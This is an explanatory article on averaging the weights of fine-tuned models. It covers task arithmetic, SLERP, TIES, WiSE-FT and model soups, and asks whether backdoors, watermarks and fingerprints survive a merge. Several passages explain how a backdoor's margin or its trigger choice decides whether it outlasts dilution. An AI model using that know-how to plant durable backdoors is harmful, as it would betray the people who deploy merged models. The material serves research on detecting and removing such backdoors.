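# Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models, and what happens to backdoors, watermarks and other injected behaviours

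## What is averaged, and what counts as an injected behaviour

Model merging combines the weights of two or more neural networks into one network without further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a present-day language model, that determine the network's output for a given input. Developers first set them in a long, expensive pre-training run, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning is a much shorter second run on narrower material, such as medical text or German, that changes the weights slightly. Many people fine-tune the same few base models, so public repositories hold thousands of networks with identical structure and slightly different weights, and anyone can average those weights position by position.

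Merged models usually work. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee’s MergeKit*, averaged a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B with the chat version of the same base model. The merged model scored 39.1% on US medical licensing questions, against 38.4% for the medical parent and 35.9% for the chat parent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 48.4%, against 33.1% and 46.4% for the parents. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, combined a mathematics and a German fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in equal parts, and the merged model scored between its parents. It scored 42.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 47.1% for the mathematics parent and 36.8% for the German parent, and 54.7% on a German version of MMLU, against 52.3% and 58.3%. Merging is common, and Scharff and colleagues report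 over 40 thousand merged models on the repository Hugging Face.

### The average and the task vector

Write θ for the whole list of a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name task vector to the change that fine-tuning makes, τ = θ_ft − θ_base, where θ_ft stands for the fine-tuned weights. Now blend the fine-tuned model with its base and let α be the share of the fine-tuned one:

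αθ_ft + (1 − α)θ_base = α(θ_base + τ) + (1 − α)θ_base = θ_base + ατ

The base comes through whole, whatever the share. Only the fine-tuning update shrinks. The same holds for k parents from one base, each with a share of 1/k:

(θ_1 + … + θ_k)/k = θ_base + (τ_1 + … + τ_k)/k

A toy classifier with three weights illustrates this. It scores a film review by adding the first weight for each word of praise, the second for each complaint, and the third if the phrase "cobalt teapot" occurs anywhere. A score above zero means "positive". The base model's weights are (1, −1, 0). Fine-tuning changes them to (1.4, −1, 5), so the task vector is (0.4, 0, 5). The fine-tuned model gives praise somewhat more weight, which is a harmless improvement, but also adds a large bonus for a phrase that has nothing to do with films. Averaging it equally with the base gives the weights (1.2, −1, 2.5).

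Now suppose the same parent is averaged with nine others that were fine-tuned on ordinary reviews. Fine-tuning also raised their first weight by 0.4 but left their third at zero, so the average of all ten is (1.4, −1, 0.5). The average keeps the full 0.4 increase for praise, because all ten parents share it, but only a tenth of the bonus for the teapot.

Averaging weights differs from averaging outputs. An ensemble runs every model on the input and averages their answers, so the compute it needs grows with the number of models. A merged model needs no more compute to run than one parent. The documentation for Arcee's *mergekit*, a widely used merging toolkit, lists this advantage near the top. The two methods give the same result for the toy classifier because its score is a plain weighted sum. They differ when one weight multiplies the result of another, as happens in any network with layers.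 For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. It returns the input unchanged with weights (1, 1) and also with (−1, −1), so an ensemble of the two does the same. But averaging the weights gives (0, 0), and the merged network returns zero for every input.

This is why Goddard and colleagues require models to share an architecture and starting weights for the simple merging methods. When models are fine-tuned from the same base, their weights usually stay close enough for the average to work.

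### Shares and merging coefficients

The shares in a linear average sum to 1. Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, does not require this. It adds the task vectors together, multiplies the sum by a merging coefficient λ, and adds the result to the base. With a single task vector, λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ weakens the skill by moving the weights in the opposite direction. The person merging normally picks λ by testing several values on held-out data.

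The difference matters a good deal for anything that only one parent carries. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on merged image classifiers, gives the common settings as λ = 0.3 for task arithmetic, however many parents there are, and 1/k for the plain average. With ten parents, task arithmetic therefore keeps three times as much of each update, and the toy's teapot weight would be 1.5 instead of 0.5. A report that some behaviour "survived a merge of ten models" is therefore hard to interpret without the coefficient. The coefficients a user enters may not be the ones applied, since the linear method in Arcee's *mergekit* rescales them to sum to 1 unless the user switches that off.

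People also merge models that are themselves merges, and then the shares multiply. If a parent has a share of 0.5 in one merge, and that merge has a share of 0.5 in the next, the parent's effective share is 0.25.

### SLERP and TIES

Two other methods recur in the experiments. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, treats the weights of two parents as arrows and moves along the arc between them rather than the straight line, which keeps the result from coming out shorter than its parents. *SimMerge* (2026) applies it layer by layer, as it does the linear average. For a position t along the arc and an angle Ω between the arrows, *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which merges search-ranking models this way, gives the formula

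[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_b

At the midpoint between the two models, both multipliers equal 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)). When the angle Ω between the parents is 5 degrees, that is 0.5005, so SLERP is almost equal to the plain average when the parents point in nearly the same direction. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) switches to linear interpolation in that case. SLERP takes only two models at a time (*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, 2026), so larger merges have to proceed pair by pair.

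SLERP can also refer to a second operation. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) interpolates along the arc between the task vectors instead of between the full sets of weights. Task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042, where 0 is exactly perpendicular. Halfway between two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, each is multiplied by about 0.71, so an update that would lose half its size under ordinary SLERP loses less than a third.

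*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which also works on task vectors. It trims each vector by resetting all but the largest changes to zero. Then, for each weight, it chooses the direction, up or down, with the larger total change across the task vectors, and averages only the changes in that direction. Across eleven tasks, keeping only the largest 20% of changes gave about the same performance as keeping all of them.

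The last step matters for planted behaviours because it leaves zeros out of the average. If only one parent in ten has changed a weight, TIES divides that change by one. In the toy example, the teapot weight comes out at the full 5, provided it survives the trimming and λ is 1. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that sums the processed task vectors and multiplies by 0.3, which would leave 1.5. Scharff and colleagues use one of the two parents as the base, so only one task vector remains. There are then no conflicts of direction to settle, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes of its own similar set-up. Two results for "TIES" may therefore come from rather different calculations.

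### Backdoors, watermarks and fingerprints

An injected behaviour is one that somebody deliberately trained or wrote into one parent and that the other parents lack. The teapot bonus is a backdoor, an injected behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The classifier behaves normally on reviews without the phrase, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), which examines merging as a remedy, describes two ways a backdoor can get into a text classifier, through poisoned training data or through an attacker's later changes to the weights. In image classifiers the trigger is often a small patch in a fixed place.

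Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered inputs that produce the intended output. In the toy example, a tester would insert the phrase into negative reviews and count how many the model labels positive. The tester would leave out reviews that were already positive, because they would inflate the rate.

An ASR should be compared with the rate at which a clean model, one without the backdoor, gives the same output on the same inputs. Suppose a clean classifier mistakes 9 in 100 negative reviews for positive ones. That 9% is the clean floor. If merging lowers a backdoored model's ASR from 100% to 10%, the backdoor has almost no effect left. With two classes, a model that has broken down and guesses at random has an ASR of 50%, even with no backdoor at work. The choice of trigger can also raise the floor. Zhang and colleagues search for trigger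 patterns that already push a clean pre-trained model towards the intended answer, so part of the ASR would appear even if nobody had changed the weights. The fairest comparison uses the same trigger on a merge of clean parents, since merging by itself can change how often a model errs.

A watermark is a statistical signal in a model's generated text that the holder of a secret key can detect. The best-known family, which Scharff and colleagues call Red-Green, uses the key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes the green ones somewhat more likely. A watermarked recipe for onion soup might read like any other recipe but contain more green tokens than chance would explain. Normally the software that picks each token applies this bias while the model runs. This doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because users run it with their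 own software. Developers therefore train the model to imitate watermarked output, which puts the bias in the weights, where merging can change it.

The detector counts green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and each token is an independent draw, 200 tokens of unmarked text contain 50 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. A detector with a threshold of 65 wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts, which is its false positive rate (FPR). The true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR is the percentage of watermarked texts that the detector catches when its threshold is set this way. Scharff and colleagues measured a rate of 98.7% on 500 English prompts for a trained-in watermark of this type before any merging. Unlike the ASR, this measure has a clean floor fixed by its definition, because the threshold is set so that a model with no watermark scores about 1%.

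A fingerprint is a secret set of prompts and expected answers that an owner uses to recognise a model. For example, an owner might train a model to reply "marmalade lighthouse" when asked which lantern the badger prefers. If a competitor's product gives the same reply, it very likely contains the owner's weights. The measure is the percentage of secret prompts that produce the expected answer, and a clean model should score close to zero because it is very unlikely to give such answers by chance. Technically, this type of fingerprint is a backdoor, but its owner hopes it will survive merging, while a user who merges models hopes that a stranger's backdoor will disappear.

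Some injected behaviours need neither a trigger nor a key. A political slant or a willingness to give harmful advice that was trained into one parent can show up in any conversation. Testers measure how often it does and again compare the rate with that of a clean model.

### Why the behaviour need not shrink with the update

A linear average scales each parent's update by that parent's share. The behaviour the update produces doesn't always scale in the same proportion, as the toy classifier shows. One test uses negative reviews with the phrase inserted and no words of praise, half containing one complaint and half containing two.

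| Model | Teapot weight | One complaint | Two complaints | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored parent alone | 5 | positive | positive | 100% |
| Half-and-half blend with the base | 2.5 | positive | positive | 100% |
| Ten parents, task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 | 1.5 | positive | negative | 50% |
| Ten parents, equal shares | 0.5 | negative | negative | 0% |
| Ten parents, TIES with λ = 1 | 5 | positive | positive | 100% |

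Halving the update doesn't change the attack success rate (ASR), while cutting it to a tenth removes the backdoor. When the fine-tuned model is blended with the base, the ASR is 100% if the fine-tuned model's share is above 0.4, 50% if it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and zero if it is 0.2 or less. The survival threshold, which is the lowest share at which the behaviour still appears, depends on the size of the teapot bonus and on how negative the test reviews are.

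Watermarks have a different kind of threshold, which is set in the detector. Suppose 60% of a watermarked model's tokens are green, against 25% in unmarked text, and assume for the sake of argument that this excess shrinks in proportion to the model's share of the average. At a share of one half, 200 tokens would contain about 85 green ones, well above the detection threshold of 65. At a share of one tenth, they would contain 57 on average, and the detector would miss most texts. With 2,000 tokens at that same share, the threshold is about 545 and the diluted watermark would produce about 570 green tokens, so the detector would again catch most texts.

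In a real network, an update's effect passes through dozens of layers, and the other parents' updates act on the same layers. Nobody can calculate from the weights how much of a behaviour will survive at each share, as one can in the three-number teapot example. Researchers instead have to train the behaviour into a model, merge that model at several shares, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

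## Blending a fine-tuned model with the base it came from

The simplest merge combines a fine-tuned model with its own base. The merged weights are θ_base + ατ, where τ is the change fine-tuning made to the weights and α is the fine-tuned model's share. As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from the base to the fine-tuned model. Practitioners blend models this way to recover abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. This is also the easiest merge in which to study an injected behaviour, because it contains no update except the one that carries the behaviour.

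The models on this line won't necessarily work. Blends of large networks can fail as completely as the average of the two-weight networks did. Whether they do depends mostly on how much training the two parents share.

### Loss barriers

To find out whether the models on a line work, researchers compute the loss at a series of points along it. Loss is a measure of how far a model's outputs are from the correct ones on a given dataset, and training is the process of reducing it. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line rises above a straight interpolation between the losses of the two ends:

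barrier = max over α of { L(αθ_1 + (1 − α)θ_2) − [αL(θ_1) + (1 − α)L(θ_2)] }

Here L is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. Two models are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) give this definition in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also measures barriers against an interpolation between the two models' losses.

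Suppose a base model has a loss of 2.0 on medical questions and its fine-tuned version has a loss of 0.4. At α = 0.25 the interpolated loss is 1.6, so a blend with a loss of 1.9 is 0.3 above that. *BUMP* (2026) and several other papers subtract the mean of the two end losses from the blend's loss, instead of the interpolated loss. This works for two models with about the same loss, which is the case *BUMP* considers, but it would be misleading here. Even if the loss fell steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 along the line, the mean would be 1.2 and the formula would give a barrier of 0.8, located at the base model.

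Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how much training two networks have to share before their weights can be blended without a large rise in error. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' final weights, and called the copies linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. When they made the copies before any training, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Copies made somewhat later ended up linearly connected. They had to share the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and the first 20% for the much larger ResNet-50.

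Copies made later also had fewer training steps left in which to drift apart, which might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two types of network, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split, however late it came. The barriers were the same as before, so in these networks the result was due to the shared early training rather than the number of steps after the split.

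A fine-tuned model shares all of its pre-training with its base, but afterwards it trains on different data. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays and quick line drawings. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned versions, and some blends were slightly better than either, which is also why averaging many fine-tuned runs can work. When they instead trained pairs of networks on the same tasks from random weights, they found clear barriers, even when both networks in a pair started from the same weights.

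The fine-tuned networks had also stayed fairly close to the base. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between sets of weights. For a clip-art task, the distance was 157 between the base and a fine-tuned network, 178 between two fine-tuned networks, and 822 between two networks trained from random starts. On the X-ray task, the fine-tuned networks were 200 apart and those trained from random starts were 255 apart, a much smaller difference. Yet the pair with random starts had a barrier and the fine-tuned pair did not, so closeness can't be the whole explanation.

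The order of the neurons may also be part of the explanation. Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Two separately trained networks may therefore have similar neurons in different positions, and averaging their weights would mix unrelated neurons. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity typically requires either a shared early stretch of training or reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) develops matching methods for independently trained vision and language models. A fine-tuned model normally doesn't need reordering, because it inherits the neuron order of its base. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the shared pre-trained start the most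 important single factor and says that fine-tuning typically leaves a model in the same region of low loss, or basin, as its base.

### WiSE-FT

Most of these experiments compared two models trained on the same task. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) instead measured accuracy along the line from the base to its fine-tuned version. They named the method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". The base must already be able to do the task, or accuracy at its end of the line would not be meaningful. They mainly used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. This lets CLIP label images without fine-tuning. It labels a picture as a lemon if "a photo of a lemon" scores higher than the captions for all the other objects.

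Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then tested blends on ImageNet and five variants of it. One variant is a new set of similar photos. The other four contain, respectively, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photos that an older network had misclassified. A difference like this between training and test images is called a distribution shift. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

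| Test images | Base (α = 0) | Blend (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| Fresh photos | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Renditions | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| Sketches | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Varied scenes | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| Misclassified photos | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five variants | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered mean accuracy on its variants by 4.8. An equal average of the base and fine-tuned weights, which halves the fine-tuning update, scored 0.6 points higher on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model and had a higher mean accuracy on the variants than the base.

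On ImageNet and all five variants, accuracy at every α was at or above a straight line drawn between the accuracies of the base and fine-tuned models. The midpoint of that line is 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the variants, and the blend at α = 0.5 beat both figures by more than 5 points. On each of the six test sets, some blend was better than both models. Picking the best α for each row of the table adds little, giving 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the variants. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing else is known about the task.

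They found similar gains on seven other image datasets, including textures, food and cars, where a blend with α = 0.5 beat the fine-tuned model by 0.6 to 2.8 points on the task it was fine-tuned for. The best α varies between models. For a large vision transformer pre-trained on a different image collection, they report that a blend with α = 0.8 scored 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the shifted images and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

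Blending also made up for a poor choice of learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes through the data at two rates, one ten times the other. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, a difference that testing on ImageNet alone would hardly have revealed. Blending the higher-rate model with its base removed the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, so even this more aggressive fine-tuning had not created a barrier between the two models' weights.

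### Blending language models to limit forgetting

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Language models also lose old abilities during fine-tuning, which is called forgetting. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) explains that a smaller shift in the weights reduces forgetting but may also leave the model with less of the new skill. Blending with the base is one way to make the shift smaller. Others include penalizing large moves from the starting weights during training and freezing some of the weights.

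*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) measures both sides of this trade-off in Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on mathematics. A WiSE-FT blend of the fine-tuned model and its base scored 0.04 points above the base on commonsense reasoning, so these tests detected no forgetting. But the blend scored 9.94 points below the fully fine-tuned model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The paper's own method gives more weight during fine-tuning to examples the base already handles well. The resulting model scored only 1.37 points below the fully fine-tuned model on GSM8K and 0.18 points below the base on commonsense reasoning.

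The CLIP blend had no such loss. One result from one small language model doesn't establish that language models in general lose more from blending, and a larger α would presumably have kept more of the mathematical skill. But the result is a reason not to assume that applying half of an update always preserves a skill in full.

A blend can also combine an early and a late checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) does this because early checkpoints produce more varied answers, while late ones are more often right at the first attempt. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, blending raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Reinforcement learning starting from the blend reached higher first-attempt accuracy, with less data, than when it started from either checkpoint. *System 1&2 Synergy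 via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) blends an instruction-following model with a "thinking" model. It argues from linear connectivity that the models in between will work properly.

Other remedies for forgetting can work as well as blending, or better. *Forget About It* (2025) averages the weights with an earlier checkpoint during training instead of afterwards, and reports cases where this does not beat rehearsal (retraining on old data). *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that rehearsal with pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting. Unlike rehearsal, blending requires no suitable data or further training, so anyone who downloads a suspicious fine-tune of a public base model can try it with only the two sets of weights.

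### The survival threshold

Half of a fine-tuning update can preserve a whole skill because a classifier gives whichever answer has the highest score. The margin of an answer is its score minus that of the best alternative. A margin of 0.1 produces the same answer as a margin of 10, so an update can shrink considerably before any answer changes.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of when an injected behaviour survives. Let m be the margin of the behaviour's output on some input, such as "positive" for a negative film review that contains the teapot phrase. For a small change in the weights, the margin changes roughly in proportion:

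m(θ_base + ατ) ≈ m(θ_base) + α × (slope of m along τ)

This is a first-order approximation, which means that it leaves out every term with α² or a higher power. If the slope stays the same over the whole line, the margin moves in equal steps from its value in the base to its value in the fine-tuned model. Say the margin is m0 below zero in the base and m1 above zero in the fine-tuned model. The blend's margin is then −m0 + α(m0 + m1), and it crosses zero at

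α* = m0 / (m0 + m1)

This is the survival threshold for that input. The blended model gives the base's answer below it and shows the injected behaviour above it. The margins in the next table are invented for illustration.

| Margin in the base | Margin in the fine-tuned model | Survival threshold | Margin at α = 0.5 | Behaviour at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +8 | 4/12 = 0.33 | +2 | present |
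| −4 | +2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | −1 | absent |
| +1 | +8 | none | +4.5 | present |

A test of the fine-tuned model alone would give the first two behaviours an ASR of 100% each, but only one of them survives an equal blend. In the last row the base already produces the output, so no blend with the base can remove it. This would happen with a trigger pattern that makes even a clean model produce the output, and attackers can search for such patterns.

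The formula also reproduces the toy classifier's two thresholds. With the teapot phrase, a review with one complaint scores −1 in the base and +4 in the fine-tuned model, so its threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. A review with two complaints scores −2 and +3, so its threshold is 2/5 = 0.4. The ASR at a given share is the percentage of test inputs whose thresholds are below that share. As α falls, the ASR drops suddenly if the thresholds are close together and gradually if they are spread out.

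A behaviour needs a large margin to survive when the fine-tuned model has only a small share of the blend. m1 has to equal m0 for a threshold of one half, and has to be nine times m0 for a threshold of one tenth. A margin that large is plausible because nothing in ordinary training stops the margin from growing long after the answer is right, and an attacker has a reason to make it grow.

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer. In that case, as in the toy classifier, blending the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the outputs. Accuracy still didn't change linearly with α. On ImageNet, the base model's accuracy was 76.6% and the fine-tuned model's was 85.2%, while the blend with α = 0.5 reached 83.7%. The blend kept about four-fifths of the gain, even though every output had moved exactly halfway.

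Wortsman and colleagues also measured margins here, as the difference between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet, and the base had larger margins under distribution shift. When the two disagreed, the blend agreed with the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet and with the base more often on most of the shifted images. This suggests why a blend can outperform both models. Suppose the correct answer for one image scores 1 point below the best wrong answer in the base and 5 points above it in the fine-tuned model, and the reverse is true for a second image. If these gaps change linearly with the fine-tuned model's share of the blend, the first image is classified correctly at any share above 0.17 and the second at any share below 0.83. An equal blend therefore gets both right, while each model alone gets one wrong.

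The same arithmetic can preserve an injected behaviour. If the fine-tuned model is very confident on triggered inputs and the base only mildly favours another answer, the blend will give the fine-tuned model's answer.

### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The estimate is an illustration, not a reliable way to find a real model's threshold from the margins at its two ends. It is wrong when the behaviour depends on changes in several layers. Suppose fine-tuning gives an early layer a trigger detector of strength 3, and a later layer multiplies the detector's signal by 4. Together they add 12 to the margin, raising it from −4 in the base to +8. Both strengths are zero in the base, so in a blend they are 3α and 4α, and together they add 12α² to the margin. At α = 0.5 this is only 3, which makes the margin −1 instead of the predicted +2. The threshold is the square root of 4/12, about 0.58,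 although the margins at the two ends are the same as in the first row of the table.

If a third layer took part in the same way, the threshold would rise to about 0.69. A behaviour that depends on a chain of new steps can therefore disappear sooner than the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate a behaviour's strength, because many networks contain functions that flatten out above a certain input. If the trigger signal reaches that level at a small α, the behaviour will be at full strength long before α = 1. Measuring the margin at a few points between α = 0 and α = 1 would show whether it changes in a straight line.

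Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the one with the highest score. With only two candidate tokens and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, a margin of m gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 2% for a margin of −4 and 27% for −1. The second behaviour in the table, listed as "absent" from an equal blend, would then still appear in about a quarter of samples, and a test that checks only the model's most likely answer would miss it. A watermark can be detected even if no margin crosses zero, because the detector adds up slight preferences over many tokens.

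Long answers add to the difficulty, because a worked solution can fail at any step. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets each of ten steps right 99.5% of the time and a blend gets each right 98.5% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the answer, the success rate falls from 95% to 86%. This may partly explain why the Llama blend lost so much on GSM8K while the CLIP blend lost nothing on ImageNet, where each answer is a single choice. The same would apply to an injected behaviour that requires a long, exact output, although a model that has produced the first few words of a memorised phrase often continues it correctly.

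### Learning rates and different cues

The estimate also assumes there is no barrier. If there is one, the blend may do poorly on every kind of task, and the injected behaviour may vanish along with the skills the user wanted to keep.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found that the learning rate used in fine-tuning affects whether a barrier appears between a base and its fine-tuned version. They added a small box to training pictures, at a position that depended on the correct label, so a network could determine the label from the box alone. They trained a base on these pictures, then fine-tuned it on pictures without boxes for 100 passes through the data. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the base and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned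 network stopped using the box.

The box works much like the trigger of a backdoor, except that here the base carries the behaviour and the fine-tuning is clean. In a related test, Lubana and colleagues took a base trained on pictures of which 60% contained the box, and fine-tuned it at a medium learning rate on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The fine-tuned network labelled 75.7% of pictures correctly when they had no box, 98.4% when the box was in the position that matched the label, and 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When they replaced the picture but kept the box, the network still gave the label that matched the box 83.4% of the time. Clean fine-tuning had left the old behaviour almost unchanged, and blending such a model with its base would not remove it.

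A barrier appeared even at small learning rates when the box matched the label in every one of the base's training pictures. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a base had learned to classify pictures only by their boxes. It had no useful features for the fine-tuned network to reuse, so that network had to learn the task in a different way.

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if there is a barrier between two models even after their neurons are reordered, the models must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it elsewhere with experiments. They also point out that the reverse doesn't follow, since two models that rely on different features may still be linearly connected. This matters more for backdoors than the conjecture itself, because a backdoored model may be connected to its clean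 base by a line on which every model handles ordinary inputs well, while the response to the trigger changes abruptly at some point along it. A low barrier on ordinary data doesn't show where that point lies. Lubana and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy along the line on altered pictures, with the box removed or moved. Someone testing a merge for a backdoor would have to do the same with triggered inputs.

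Barriers can also separate models that share a base and have almost the same accuracy. Juneja and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. On ordinary test questions they fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and larger ones between them. The clusters' average accuracies were 84.4% and 83.9%.

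The difference between the clusters appeared on questions designed to catch models that only check whether two sentences share the same main words. Such a model would accept that "The dog scared the cat" implies both "The cat was scared by the dog", which is correct, and "The dog was scared by the cat", which is not. On these questions, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. Both scores are low, but the smaller cluster was relying almost entirely on the shortcut. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of neurons that would remove the barriers and found that the neurons were already aligned.

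Longer training did not bring the clusters together. In a second set of models, trained to detect whether two questions meant the same thing, those near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger cluster as training continued, while those near the centre of a cluster moved further into it. Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, remained connected however long they trained after the split, so the length of fine-tuning is by itself a poor guide to whether models will stay connected.

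These were all pairs of fine-tuned models. BERT has no trained output layer for the task before fine-tuning, so it couldn't serve as one end of the line as CLIP did. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether there was a barrier between the base and either cluster, but it does show that a shared base doesn't guarantee good blends between its descendants.

Limited pre-training may also partly explain the clusters. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, did much better on the trick questions and showed no clear clusters after fine-tuning, although some of its barriers were about as high as BERT's. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer alone before training the rest of the network, the barriers became much smaller and the two clusters largely disappeared.

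## Averaging many fine-tuned versions of one model: the model-soups experiments

Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, varying the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They then keep the version that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the weights of several versions instead, and called the merged model a soup and its parents ingredients. A soup combines many fine-tuned models of the same base, unlike the earlier WiSE-FT, which blended a single fine-tuned model with its base.

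Each of the k parents in a soup normally has a share of 1/k, so the number of parents matters a good deal for an injected behaviour. That number depends on the recipe.

### Uniform, greedy and learned soups

The uniform soup averages every model from the sweep in equal parts. It needs no further data, but a few badly trained models can make it perform poorly.

The greedy soup needs a validation set, meaning labelled examples kept apart from both the training data and the final test. For ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues held back about 2% of the training pictures. They ranked the models by accuracy on these pictures and started the soup with the best one. They then went through the rest of the list once, adding each model to the average and keeping it only if accuracy on the held-back pictures did not fall. Every model they kept had an equal share in the final average.

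Suppose the best of four models scores 80.0% on the validation set. Adding the second raises the score to 80.4%, so it stays. Adding the third lowers the score to 80.1%, so it is left out. Adding the fourth to the first two gives 80.4% again, and because ties are accepted, the final soup averages three models, each weighted one third. Since a model is kept only if it doesn't lower validation accuracy, a greedy soup can't do worse than the best single model on the validation set, though it can on other data.

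In a learned soup, gradient descent adjusts each model's share of the average to reduce the loss on the validation set, keeping the shares positive and summing to 1. One variant learns separate shares for each layer. The recipe is hard to use with large networks because all the models must be in memory at once.

### The sweep of 72 CLIP models

In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on ImageNet 72 times. They chose each run's hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and how strongly to distort the training images. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on the same five shifted variants used for WiSE-FT. The table shows accuracy in per cent, sorted from the highest ImageNet score to the lowest.

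| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Learned soup, separate shares for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Ensemble (average of outputs) | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

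The greedy soup contained 5 of the 72 models. It beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet, or about 325 of the 50,000 test pictures, and by 2.9 points on the variants. The uniform soup scored 0.4 points below the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points above it on the variants. The ensemble did slightly better than the greedy soup on ImageNet and about the same on the variants, but it took much more computation to run.

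The two best single models differed by only half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points on the variants. A developer who picks one model by its ImageNet score is therefore partly relying on luck for its accuracy on other pictures, and averaging reduces that reliance.

Averaging also moves the weights closer to the base, which may explain part of the gain on the variants. If five updates have equal length and are perpendicular, their average is 0.45 times as long as each update. Real updates from the same task overlap more, but their average is still shorter than the individual updates, as in a WiSE-FT blend. This can't be the whole explanation, because both soups did better than the blends of any individual model with the base. Blending a soup with the base raised accuracy on the variants further.

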